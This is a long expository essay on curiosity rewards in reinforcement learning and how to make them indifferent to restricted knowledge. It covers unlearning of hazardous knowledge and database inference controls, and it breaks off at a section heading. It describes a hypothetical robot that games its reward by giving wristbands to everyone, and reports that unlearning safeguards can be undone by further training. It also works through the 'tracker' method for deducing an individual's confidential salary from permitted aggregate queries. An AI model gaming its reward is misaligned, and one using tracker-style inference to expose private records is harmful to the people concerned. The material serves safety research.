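# Making curiosity rewards indifferent to restricted knowledge: constructions, guarantees and leaks

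## What curiosity rewards pay for

An intrinsic reward is a bonus that a learning agent's algorithm computes from the agent's own experience. Engineers add it to the extrinsic reward, which is the reward for the task itself, so that the agent keeps exploring when the task gives little feedback. An intrinsic reward for unfamiliar observations, failed predictions or drops in uncertainty is usually called a curiosity reward. It doesn't depend on subject matter, so an agent receives as much for reading a stranger's medical file as for mapping a corridor if both are equally new to it. Designers who want the agent to leave some facts alone must therefore change the bonus, ideally so that the agent is indifferent to those facts, meaning that it receives the same reward whether or not it learns them.

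There are ordinary reasons to want a curiosity reward to be indifferent to some knowledge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper "Information Hazards" uses that phrase for the risk that true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it; the standard example is the recipe for a pathogen. Other facts are private, or would spoil a test if the agent knew them beforehand. Researchers have already tried curiosity in a field where some knowledge is dangerous. In *Curiosity in exploring chemical space*, Thiede, Krenn and colleagues (2020) gave a curiosity bonus to an agent that designs molecules. The bonus was the error of a network that predicts some property of each new molecule, such as its likeness to approved drugs. Curious agents did better on all three benchmarks (on drug-likeness, 0.918 against 0.889 without curiosity). The bonus does not distinguish medicines from poisons,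 because it depends only on how far the network misjudges a molecule's score.

### Reward for the task, reward for exploring

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training works badly when rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps, an agent that presses buttons mostly at random almost never reaches a reward, so it has little to learn from.

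The standard repair is a sum. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

r = rᵉ + η rⁱ

where rᵉ is the extrinsic reward, rⁱ the intrinsic one, and η a weight that designers can lower as training goes on. They add a warning: a bonus that never fades changes the problem the agent is solving, and can pull the final policy away from the best one for the task. So it matters a good deal whether rⁱ goes to zero once the agent has learned what there is to learn. Some bonuses do and some do not, and seeing why takes a little information theory.

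### Measuring what a coin toss teaches

The entropy of an uncertain quantity X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a two-headed coin has none. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X.

Suppose a bag holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin, and the agent draws one without looking. Its uncertainty about which coin it holds is one bit. It then tosses the coin once. Heads has a probability of 3/4, so the toss has an entropy of 0.811 bits. Tails would show that the coin is fair. Heads would make the two-headed coin twice as likely as the fair one, leaving 0.918 bits of uncertainty. On average, 0.689 bits remain after the toss, so its information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the coin, is 0.311 bits.

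The other half bit of the toss's entropy comes from chance. Even an agent that knew which coin it held couldn't predict the toss of a fair one. This uncertainty, which no amount of data can remove, is called aleatoric. Uncertainty that data can remove is called epistemic. The gap between the two widens as the agent learns. If the toss comes up tails, the agent knows that its coin is fair, so it learns nothing from further tosses, even though each has a full bit of entropy, more than the first one had.

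### The main bonuses

The oldest idea is to count visits. A typical bonus is β/√N(s,a), where N is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s and β is a scale. Counting fails in large environments because a screen of pixels hardly ever repeats exactly, and N sits at zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, got round this by reading a count off a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each observation. If the model gives an observation the probability ρ beforehand and ρ′ just after seeing it once more, the pseudo-count is

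N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If the density model's probability for a state rises from 1/4 to 2/5 after one more observation, N̂ is 1, meaning the state is nearly new. If the probability hardly changes, the model must have already been trained on many similar states, and N̂ is large. A bonus based on N̂ therefore rewards states that are rare according to the density model. With this bonus, the agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, where most published agents had scored close to zero.

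Prediction-error bonuses need a world model, which the agent learns in order to predict observations from its past and its actions. If f(s,a) is the predicted next state and s′ the actual one, the bonus is the distance ‖f(s,a) − s′‖, so it grows with the error. Of the four causes of prediction error listed in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), only a lack of training data signals novelty. The other three are that the outcome is random, that the model lacks the information or the capacity to predict it, and that training has failed to find the best fit.

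Random network distillation removes randomness and lack of capacity as sources of prediction error by setting a different prediction problem. A neural network f with fixed random weights turns each observation x into a list of numbers. Another network, f̂, trains on the agent's experience to reproduce the list, and the bonus is the squared gap ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖². Since f is deterministic, there is always a right answer to learn, and the gap shrinks for observations that resemble earlier ones. With the task reward switched off, the agent consistently found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and the best agent with both rewards often found 22. But the numbers that f̂ learns to reproduce have no meaning, so the agent can collect this bonus without learning anything about how its environment works.

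Information-gain bonuses pay for changes in belief. The agent holds a probability distribution over θ, the unknown parameters of its environment, and earns the drop in that distribution's entropy:

IG = H[p(θ|D)] − H[p(θ|D, s, a, s′)]

with D for the data so far. The average of this over possible outcomes is the mutual information between θ and the next observation. Caron and colleagues prove that such bonuses converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about the environment's dynamics and rewards. The price is computation, because nobody can maintain an exact distribution over the weights of a large network, and practical versions use approximations such as the disagreement within an ensemble of models.

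Rewarding learning progress is a rougher way to achieve the same goal. If eₙ(A) is the world model's error on some event A, and eₙ₊₁(A) is its error after one more piece of evidence, the bonus is eₙ(A) − eₙ₊₁(A). The bonus rewards better prediction and stops when the model stops improving, either because its predictions are perfect or because the remaining error is noise. Burda and colleagues say these methods require a lot of computation and are hard to scale, which is why they looked for an alternative.

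### The noisy television

In the earlier example, the agent knows that the coin is fair. If it has tossed the coin 10,000 times and every scale factor is 1, the formulas give the following rewards for one more toss.

| Bonus | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 0.01 | 1/√10,000; it falls with each visit, slowly |
| Prediction error | 0.5 | The best forecast is 0.5 and the outcome is 0 or 1 |
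| Random network distillation | Near 0 | Both faces are thoroughly familiar |
| Information gain | 0 | No belief changes |
| Learning progress | About 0 | The error was 0.5 and stays 0.5 |

Unlike the other rewards, prediction error still gives a reward of 0.5 for the millionth toss, so an agent that maximises it has every reason to keep tossing. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) explains that where transitions are random, even a perfect world model leaves an expected reward equal to the entropy of the transition, so the agent seeks out whatever has the most entropy. This is called the "noisy TV" problem, after the traditional example of a television that shows static, and the study built a literal version by adding a television and a channel-changing action to a virtual maze. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the natural example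 of leaves moving in a breeze, which no model predicts pixel by pixel and which do not matter to the agent. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) separates noise that is there whatever the agent does from noise that the agent sets off itself by pressing a button on the remote control.

A curiosity reward can leave an agent with a much worse world model than moving at random would. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests several bonuses in a grid of 30 by 30 cells, where half of the cells behave predictably and the other half produce 200 new random bits on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the world model's error on the predictable cells was 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. It was about three times as high, at 7.11, for an agent with the bonus that the paper labels "Curiosity V1", after a 1991 design by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Even a perfect model would have an error of about 7.07 on the random cells, so this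 agent predicted the learnable cells about as poorly as a perfect model would predict the random ones.

Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents show the same split without any extrinsic reward. They are idealised Bayesian agents that weight a set of hypotheses about the environment and update the weights by Bayes' rule. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) implements three of them. If ξ(e) is the probability that the agent's weighted hypotheses gave to an observation e, the Shannon agent earns −log ξ(e) and the Square agent earns −ξ(e). The Kullback-Leibler agent earns the drop in the entropy of its weights, which is information gain again. In a deterministic world, an observation can be improbable only because the agent is ignorant, so all three behave as knowledge-seekers. When Aslanides put a tile that emits random symbols next to the starting square, the Shannon and Square agents stopped exploring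 and watched it, while the Kullback-Leibler agent walked past it.

In the same thesis, the Kullback-Leibler agent explored 99 per cent of the reachable tiles in 200 steps when its hypotheses treated every tile as a separate unknown, but only 77 per cent on average when the one unknown was the location of a reward dispenser. In that case, once it had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn under its hypotheses and wandered at random. Information gain rewards knowledge only relative to the hypotheses the agent was given. The agent earns no direct reward for learning a fact that its model has no variable for, so a designer who wants to stop rewarding that knowledge will find no term to remove.

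### An alarm and a display

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) examines how far the problem extends beyond prediction error, using an environment small enough to solve exactly. A machine has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup the agent commits to one of two modes, inspection or play. Inspection immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and the machine's display then stays dark. Play does not reveal this, but it keeps the display running. The display shows a digit that follows the agent's button presses and a colour that changes at random, by a rule the agent knows from the start. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes.

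Inspecting is better exploration than playing by the paper's definition. One policy explores at least as well as another if some randomised procedure can turn the first policy's record of observations into a record that the second might have produced, to any accuracy, in every possible world. An agent that inspected knows the display's rule, so it can generate a fake display record using coin flips. An agent that played cannot reconstruct the startup answer, because a silence of any finite length is compatible with both a late alarm and no alarm. In the worst case, its best guess is wrong half of the time.

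Several well-known objectives choose the display all the same:

- With the pseudo-count bonus of Bellemare and colleagues, every optimal policy skips inspection once the scoring period reaches 64 steps. The display keeps producing varied symbols, and the dark screen does not.
- With the Shannon and Square rewards, every optimal policy skips inspection at every discount factor below 1.
- Empowerment, which rewards the mutual information between the agent's actions and a later observation, also prefers the display, because the agent controls the digit.

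Here the count bonus fades more slowly for varied symbols than for a blank screen, and that difference is enough to decide an irreversible choice. In the coin table, the bonus looked nearly safe because it fades.

An agent rewarded for information gain chooses inspection over every finite scoring period and at every discount factor below 1. This preference disappears only when undiscounted rewards continue forever. An agent in play mode then also gains a total of two bits, because the probability of a future alarm approaches zero as the silence continues, and the reward no longer distinguishes the policies. Viteri and colleagues also show that the choice of measure for belief change matters. In a second example, the agent can learn four fair bits at once, or learn three of them one after another and lose the fourth. Information gain is four bits for the first option and three for the second,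 so an agent rewarded for it learns all four. If the reward is instead the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, the single jump earns 1.875 and the three smaller steps earn 1 each, for a total of 3, so the agent chooses to learn only three bits.

The paper proves that this cannot happen under three conditions: there are finitely many possible worlds, the agent starts with a nonzero probability on each, and its undiscounted total reward equals the change in a continuous, strictly convex score of its beliefs. Any strict improvement in exploration then raises the expected total reward. Negative entropy is such a score, so the theorem covers information gain. The alarm example, which has infinitely many possible delays, shows why the guarantee needs further conditions when there are infinitely many worlds.

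These results are theoretical and assume perfect optimisers in toy worlds. An agent in training may never find the optimum, whether good or bad. The paper is also new, and according to it, AI assistants contributed to the proofs. Still, the alarm argument is short enough to check by hand, and it is hard to see what would fix the count bonus.

### Fitting the correction to the bonus

A novelty bonus does not measure knowledge, although the two are formally linked. Bellemare and colleagues prove, for a broad class of density models, that the information gain from an observation is at most 1/N̂, where N̂ is the observation's pseudo-count. The model therefore cannot learn much from a familiar observation, but it may learn a lot or nothing from a rare one.

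The obvious way to stop a curiosity bonus from rewarding an agent for learning a restricted fact is to subtract from each reward the bits the agent has just learned about that fact. This at least makes sense for an information-gain bonus, because the bonus and the deduction are in the same unit, and the chain rule for information splits the total gain into a part about the restricted fact and a remainder.

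Applying the deduction to a count bonus of 1/√N fails by the second visit, based on arithmetic from the formulas rather than an experiment. Suppose a screen displays one restricted bit. On the first visit, the bonus is 1 and the agent learns one bit, so the deduction happens to cancel the bonus. On the second visit, the agent already knows the bit, so nothing is deducted and the agent receives 0.71 for looking again. The problem is worse with prediction error. An encrypted file looks like static to an agent without the key, so the agent learns zero bits about the contents and the deduction is zero, while the prediction error stays as high as it can be. The corrected reward would keep the agent in front of the restricted file indefinitely, as a television showing static would.

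### Where these rewards are in use now

Recent work on language models has revived all of this vocabulary, and it does not always mean what it used to. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, train models on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. To the reward for a correct answer they add a bonus for perplexity, which here means how improbable the model finds its own response:

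B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | o₍<ₜ₎, q)

where q is the question, oₜ the t-th token (word fragment) of the response, T the number of tokens and π the model's own probability. They cap the bonus at a fraction of the task reward, so that the model cannot profit by writing improbable nonsense. Together with a second bonus, for disagreement among several estimates of future reward, the method gained about three points over standard training on the AIME competition problems. They had tried visit counts first, but most responses fell into the same few counting cells.

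In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) object to calling a perplexity bonus "curiosity". Curiosity in the older sense requires a model of how the environment responds to actions that improves through interaction, whereas a perplexity bonus scores the language model's own output. They are right about this difference, even if one keeps the name. No variable in the bonus represents a fact about the world, so the deduction described above cannot be applied. A designer would have to work on the responses themselves instead.

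Retrieval agents, which are language models that search for documents before answering, come closer to the classical picture. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, sample several answers with and without the retrieved text, group the answers that mean the same, and compare the two distributions. Their theory defines information gain as the drop in entropy when the text is added. They train on a different reward, log p(c*|C) − log p(c*|B), which is the rise in the log-probability of the correct answer c* when the model sees the question with evidence C instead of the bare question B. They made the change because an entropy drop also rewards a model for becoming confidently wrong. They report average gains of up to 5.4 per cent over strong retrieval baselines.

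That substitution changes how a restricted region can be protected, because the trained reward has no entropy term from which to subtract restricted bits. It rewards any document that makes the right answer more probable, so it gives full credit to a restricted document that helps answer a permitted question.

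## Declaring the restricted region and defining indifference

Before changing a curiosity reward, designers have to specify which knowledge it should stop rewarding. They can describe the same knowledge as a place, a sight, a quantity or an answer, but each description leaves something out.

In a hypothetical drug trial, a robot runs the assays. One of two vials, A and B, holds the drug and the other a placebo, and a list in a locked cupboard shows which is which. The trial only works if the staff don't know, so the designers don't want the robot to earn a bonus for finding out. In his paper on information hazards, Bostrom includes measuring the placebo effect, keeping juries impartial and anonymous voting among the accepted reasons for cultivating ignorance.

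### Four ways to write the restriction

The simplest declaration names states of the environment in which the robot gets no bonus, such as any state where the cupboard is open. A programmer can write this in one line, but it only covers the place where the designers expect the secret to be. If the drug makes patients' hands shake, the robot can work out the answer at the bedside and collect the full bonus. The rule also cancels the bonus for anything else in the cupboard, such as an unfamiliar box of pipettes.

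A declaration over observations withholds the bonus for any image or text that contains the list, so somebody must build a recogniser for it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built one to keep a language model from learning biology related to weapons. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. In the last stage of training, removing every flagged document would have cut 9.36 per cent of the documents. Only 4.96 per cent were removed when a trained text classifier checked the flagged documents, because it classified nearly half of them as harmless.

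Recognisers also miss some answers, because the same answer can arrive in many forms. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a reader who wonders how a dark stain got onto a wall in a novel. The reader can find out by reading on or by asking someone who has finished the book. Similarly, the robot might get its answer by overhearing the pharmacist.

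A variable is the natural unit to restrict when the bonus rewards information gain. Let R be 1 if vial A holds the drug and 0 otherwise. Declaring R restricted covers it however the robot learns its value, and designers can measure in bits how much each observation reveals about it. But the agent's world model needs a variable that corresponds to R. A network trained on camera images may not represent the contents of the vials at all, and if it does, no label shows where in its weights.

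Database designers usually restrict questions or propositions. In *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (2015), an administrator writes the restriction as a query. In a social network, for example, the policy FoF(John, x) covers everyone on John's friend list. A program called a censor decides which answers users may see, and the best censors reveal as much as they can without compromising the policy. *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (2017) adds degrees of belief. Each secret consists of a set of users, a sentence and a threshold. For example, everyone except Carl must assign "Carl has cancer" a probability below 1/2.

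Such a threshold allows a user's belief to climb from 1 per cent to 49 per cent. It also allows the belief to drop to zero, so the user may learn for certain that Carl does not have cancer. With two vials, ruling out A identifies B. To prevent this, the designers would need to declare the opposite sentence secret too.

Language models have no convenient variables either, so researchers often declare the restricted region as a list of questions. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, had specialists write multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. The first version had 4,157 questions. *ICCU* (2026) counts 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry, for a total of 3,668.

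A list like this gives examples from the restricted region but doesn't define its boundary. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to forget the material, its biology score fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, where guessing gives 25. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 per cent. But the model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which the researchers had wanted it to keep.

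These forms are closely related. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) treat any event as a function that assigns each complete history of observations and actions a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the event happened. This turns "the robot opened the cupboard" or "the robot saw the list" into a variable. A question can also be treated as a variable if the world model can represent its possible answers. From here on, R stands for a variable, which loses little generality.

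### Five things "off limits" can mean

A designer who says that R is off limits to an agent could mean any of the following:

- Learning R earns the agent no reward.
- Avoiding R earns the agent no reward.
- The agent does not learn R.
- The agent does not hold R, in its memory or its weights.
- The agent does not use R.

Indifference concerns only the reward the agent gets for learning or avoiding R. It doesn't prevent the agent from learning, holding or using R, so an indifferent robot that passes the open cupboard may well read the list.

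An agent can also be unable to learn something that matters to its reward. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) describes an "oblivious agent", which can neither inspect nor change a hidden part of its own utility function (the function that scores outcomes). It can't learn about that part by acting either, only from outside feedback. This barrier is separate from the agent's incentives, which aren't neutral in this design because the agent tries to behave well so that its overseers have no reason to explain what it did wrong.

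Neither holding knowledge nor using it implies the other. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) tests SciGuard, a safety system built around GPT-4, on the chemistry questions from WMDP. SciGuard was instructed to pick an answer at random whenever a question might involve something hazardous. Accuracy fell from 69 per cent for GPT-4 alone to 43 per cent, although the underlying model still held the knowledge. Random answers would have scored about 25 per cent, so the system must have tried to answer many of the questions correctly.

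O'Brien and colleagues found the reverse. Their filtered models lacked the restricted biology but could use it when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. The same would apply to a retrieval agent that earns a bonus for useful documents.

Showing that a model has lost a piece of knowledge is hard. Li and colleagues searched their model's internal activations for the forgotten answers and did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that the knowledge was gone. That conclusion now looks optimistic, because O'Brien and colleagues later reported that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards of this general type within a few hundred steps of further training. Their own filtered models, which had seen much less of the material to begin with, resisted such training for up to 10,000 steps.

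A corrected curiosity reward does not prevent the robot from learning what is in the cupboard, so a designer who needs the robot to be ignorant of it should also keep the cupboard locked.

### Two bits and five actions

A small example is enough to test a definition of indifference. The agent faces two independent fair bits, a permitted bit P and a restricted bit R. It knows the rules but neither value, and it has five possible actions. Read P displays P, and Read R displays R. Read XOR displays 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Coin displays a fresh random flip, and Wait displays nothing. The table gives the information gain from each action, in bits.

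| Action | About the pair, at the start | About R, at the start | About the pair, after Read P | About R, after Read P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Read XOR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An uncorrected information-gain bonus equals the information gained about the pair, so at the start each of the three Read actions earns one bit. Coin's outcome is just as unpredictable, but it earns nothing because it gives no information about the pair.

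What Read XOR reveals about R depends on what the agent already knows. At the start, its display leaves R at even odds. Once the agent has read P, the same display determines R: if P is 1 and the bits are equal, R is 1. A fixed list of forbidden screens does not account for this dependence. In a world with more than two facts, finding every combination of screens that reveals R is a separate task.

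### A definition

The technical sense of "indifference" comes from work on agents that people may need to switch off or redirect. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate it with a robot whose job is to give wristbands to adults at the door of a concert venue and later serve drinks to people wearing them. The robot gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses a point for each mistake found by an inspector, who checks one customer in a hundred. Giving wristbands only to people who look old enough would earn it about 0.50 points per customer. It gives them to everybody instead, because that earns 0.99. The designers wanted the reward to depend on the wristband without giving the robot a reason to change who wears one.

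Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Learning R is riggable for an agent that can choose Read R. The designers therefore need a reward that is the same whether or not the agent learns R.

A test from database research can be adapted to define indifference. According to *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024), a system guarantees confidentiality only if it gives the same answers from data with secrets as from data without them. For indifference, the agent's reward must stay the same instead. This requirement is much weaker, because it removes the reward for learning the secret but doesn't hide it.

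Neither paper is about curiosity, so the following definition is a derivation from their ideas and not a published standard. Take two courses of action, π and π′. The course π leaves the agent with a record O of what it observed. The course π′ leaves it with the same record plus an extra item E, at a moment when π shows a blank. The two courses differ only in what they reveal about R if

H(E | O, R) = 0 and I(P; E | O) = 0.

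The equation on the left means that an agent with the record O could have predicted E exactly if it had also known R. The one on the right means that E adds nothing to what O already reveals about P. An intrinsic reward is indifferent to R if, for every such pair of courses and from every point in the agent's history,

J(π) = J(π′),

where J is the expected sum of intrinsic rewards from that point on. The sum has no discount, because a discount would make the total depend on when each item arrives.

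The phrase "from every point" rules out rewards that are neutral only at the start. Suppose the agent gets +1 for discovering that R is 1 and −1 for discovering that R is 0. At the start, these average to zero, so Read R looks no better than Wait. If the agent then gets a hint that R is 1 with probability 0.9, the expected reward for Read R rises to 0.8, and the agent chooses it over Wait.

The uncorrected bonus fails the definition. At the start, Read R earns one bit and Wait earns none, although the display contains only R. Read P followed by Read XOR earns two bits, while Read P followed by Wait earns one. The definition also covers this pair, because an agent that knows both P and R can predict the XOR.

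Knowing R does not help to predict XOR at the start, so the definition sets no reward for Read XOR on its own. It does require that reading XOR and then P earn the same total as waiting and then reading P. If that total is one bit, designers can give the whole bit for Read XOR and nothing for the Read P that follows, or the other way round. Coin also falls outside the definition, because nobody can predict a fresh flip, so an agent can be indifferent to R and still spend its life watching static.

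In practice, two courses of action rarely leave identical records. Viteri and colleagues supply a measure that could serve as a tolerance. It is the smallest worst-case error, across possible worlds, that a randomised procedure can achieve in turning one record into the other, where error is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In their alarm example, it is (1 − s)/2 for a policy that chooses inspection with probability s. If designers applied this measure to the permitted part of two records, values near zero in both directions would mean that the courses of action differ little except in what they reveal about R.

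### Free, priced, accidental and preventable

Psychologists often measure curiosity by what people will give up for an answer. In the trivia experiments that Ady and colleagues survey, participants spent a token, broke the seal on an envelope or chose to wait. The same test works for artificial agents. The next table compares three rewards in four situations. Learning R earns 1 under the uncorrected reward, 0 under an indifferent one and −1 under an averse one. Where a choice requires giving up reward, the amount is 0.2. R has no other use.

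| Situation | Uncorrected | Indifferent | Averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| R is free | Reads it | Tie | Declines |
| R costs 0.2 | Pays and reads it | Declines | Declines |
| R appears by accident | Gains 1 | Gains 0 | Loses 1 |
| R will appear unless the agent pays 0.2 | Lets it appear | Lets it appear | Pays to prevent it |

The most useful tests offer the agent something at a price. If the offer is R, the uncorrected agent buys it, while the indifferent and averse agents both decline. A designer who runs only this test could mistake aversion for indifference. Offering protection from R distinguishes the two, because the averse agent buys it and the indifferent agent doesn't.

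Offering R without requiring the agent to give anything up shows much less. The indifferent agent has no reason to prefer either choice, so a tie-breaking rule or a small error in its estimates will determine whether it reads R. It might read R half the time, and that would not be evidence against the correction.

Penalizing an agent for an accident can change its behavior, even though the agent had no choice to make. Training adjusts the policy to the reward it produces, so the penalty lowers the value of everything that led up to the accident. The agent may then come to avoid the whole corridor outside the cupboard.

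The last situation is the most likely to bother a designer. The indifferent agent could have stayed ignorant of R by giving up 0.2, but it does not, as the definition requires. A designer who finds this unacceptable wants the agent not to learn R, which is a different property and needs a different mechanism.

### The declaration discloses its subject

To withhold a bonus for restricted material, a designer has to recognise it, and the easiest way to build a recogniser is from the material itself. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model compile their blocklist from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology, and they trained their classifier partly on examples that experts had labelled. They released their models and code but not their dataset of filtered training text.

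Bostrom explains why such a collection can be risky even if every document in it is public. A list of what worries defenders shortens an adversary's long search for a promising way to do harm. He calls this an attention hazard. Clumsy suppression can make it worse, since an adversary may infer that an idea worth concealing is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

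Li and colleagues avoided part of the problem by declaring a neighbouring region. Their questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, but leave out the most dangerous knowledge. Experts flagged sensitive questions for removal, and two more specialists checked each question in biology and chemistry. The researchers kept the 122 removed biology questions as a private test. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after the researchers made the models forget the material. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy, at least in biology and with that one method of forgetting.

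How much a declaration gives away also depends on whether the secret is in the answer or the question. Ady and colleagues use the term "inostensible concept" for something that a person knows they don't know. For example, someone can wonder how a stain got onto a wall without knowing the answer. Declaring the question "Which vial holds the drug?" gives nothing away, but declaring "Why did the company hide its second trial?" reveals that there was one. Bostrom describes idea hazards, where a general idea is all the guidance a capable person needs. For these, there may be no safe way to word the question.

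Declaring the restricted region as a variable R has an advantage: software can calculate the information gain about R without being given R's value. The gain depends on how uncertain the agent is about R and how its observations vary with R, just as the table of five actions did not depend on whether either bit was 0 or 1. The designers of the drug trial could therefore correct the robot's bonus with the list still locked in the cupboard. They would still have to specify what R is about and which observations bear on it, and with an attention hazard, that specification is the sensitive part.

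The corrected reward leaks the same information. If Read P earns one bit and Read R earns nothing, although each settles an open question, then anyone who can see both the rewards and the agent's beliefs, which may include the agent, can tell which bit the designers restricted. The leak does not reveal the value of R, so it hardly matters in a blind trial. If the designers restricted a list of dangerous research topics, however, the leak could save an attacker much of the search that Bostrom describes, and the designers would have to guard the reward logs as closely as the list.

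## Finding which permitted facts reveal restricted ones

Restricting only R, the variable that records which vial holds the drug, leaves every other fact in the building permitted, and some of those facts reveal R. The inference closure of R consists of R and every set of permitted facts from which the agent could infer R. If a declaration covers only part of the closure, the agent no longer earns a bonus for opening the cupboard but can still earn one for learning R in other ways.

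Counting the bits each observation reveals about R solves only part of the problem, because the count depends on which facts the robot's world model connects. If the model treats patients' tremors and the contents of the vials as unrelated, the count will be zero when the robot sees a shaking hand, and the robot will collect the full bonus. Someone who reads the robot's notes can make the connection later, and so can the robot after an upgrade. Designers therefore have to look for the connections themselves and add them to either the model or the list of restricted facts.

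### Proof, estimate and combination

Some facts entail R. A packing slip that describes vial B as salt water shows that vial A holds the drug, so H(R | slip) = 0. Other facts are only correlated with R. If a patient who received vial A starts to shake, it becomes more likely, but not certain, that vial A holds the drug. Still other facts reveal R only in combination. The batch number on vial A doesn't identify its contents without the manufacturer's register of batches, and the register doesn't mention the trial, but a robot with both knows R. In database security, the term for collections that are more sensitive than their parts is aggregation, which Ashby, Jajodia and Smith discuss alongside inference in *NCSC Technical Report* 005.

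The two-bit example already contains a combination, since P and the XOR display together give R. It has no correlation, because P and R are independent. Suppose instead that R equals P with probability 0.9, while each bit is still fair on its own. Before reading P, the agent's uncertainty about R is one bit. Afterwards it is

H(R|P) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits,

so Read P yields I(R;P) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about R. An agent that has read nothing but the permitted bit can now guess the restricted one correctly nine times in ten.

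| Action | About the pair, at the start | About R, at the start | About R, after Read P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read P | 1 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Read R | 1 | 1 | 0.469 |
| Read XOR | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reading the XOR alone still reveals nothing about R, because P and R are equal nine times in ten whichever value R has. Restricting P would stop the leak of 0.531 bits about R, but it would also cancel the reward for the 0.469 bits about P that the agent couldn't have got from R.

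Many weak clues can together reveal a restricted fact. Suppose each patient who received vial A gives a clue that agrees with R with probability 0.6, independently of the others. One clue gives only 0.029 bits of information about R, but the majority of 101 such clues is right about 98 per cent of the time. Chris Clifton, studying how data mining affects database security, used lower bounds from pattern-recognition theory to work out which sample sizes are too small for reliable results. In the drug trial, that approach would mean capping the number of patients the robot follows, which is much less restrictive than forbidding it to look at hands.

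### The tracker

Database designers faced this problem in the 1970s. A statistical database answers queries about groups, such as their total salary, while keeping each person's record confidential. To protect those records, it can refuse queries about very small groups, but it must also refuse queries about very large ones. Otherwise, anyone could work out one person's salary by subtracting the total for everyone else from the total for the whole group.

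Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed how little these refusals protect. Their example is a college with 12 staff, whose database answers only questions that cover between 2 and 10 people. Dodd is the only female professor of computer science, so the database refuses a question about the salaries of female computer science professors. The questioner instead asks for the total salary of all five women, which is $90,000, and then for the total salary of the four women who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

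This trick needs a new formula for each victim, but a "general tracker" does not. If k is the smallest group the database will discuss and n is the number of records, a general tracker is any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members. In the college, the seven men will do. For any group C that is too small to ask about,

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T),

where q is the total for a group. For Dodd, in thousands of dollars, that is 119 + 90 − 104 − 90 = 15. The database answers all four questions, and the same seven men work for anyone else's record. Denning and colleagues conclude that almost all databases have a general tracker and that finding one is usually easy. A designer can rule general trackers out by raising k above a quarter of n, but then the database refuses most of the questions it exists to answer, and other attacks may still succeed.

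The designers of such a database have restricted statistics on small groups and permitted those on large ones. The closure also contains every combination of large groups whose totals differ by one person, and there are far too many of these to list by hand. Denning and Schlorer's *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* explains that each innocuous statistic contains a trace of the records behind it, and that enough traces together expose an individual.

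Statistics are one of many routes to restricted information. *The Inference Problem* (Farkas and Jajodia, 2002) surveyed the field, and *A systematic literature review of inference strategies* (Woodall and Brereton, 2010) collected 127 ways of inferring secret information from permitted information, drawn from 63 sources. A designer who draws up a closure from memory will probably miss some of them.

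### Drawing up the closure

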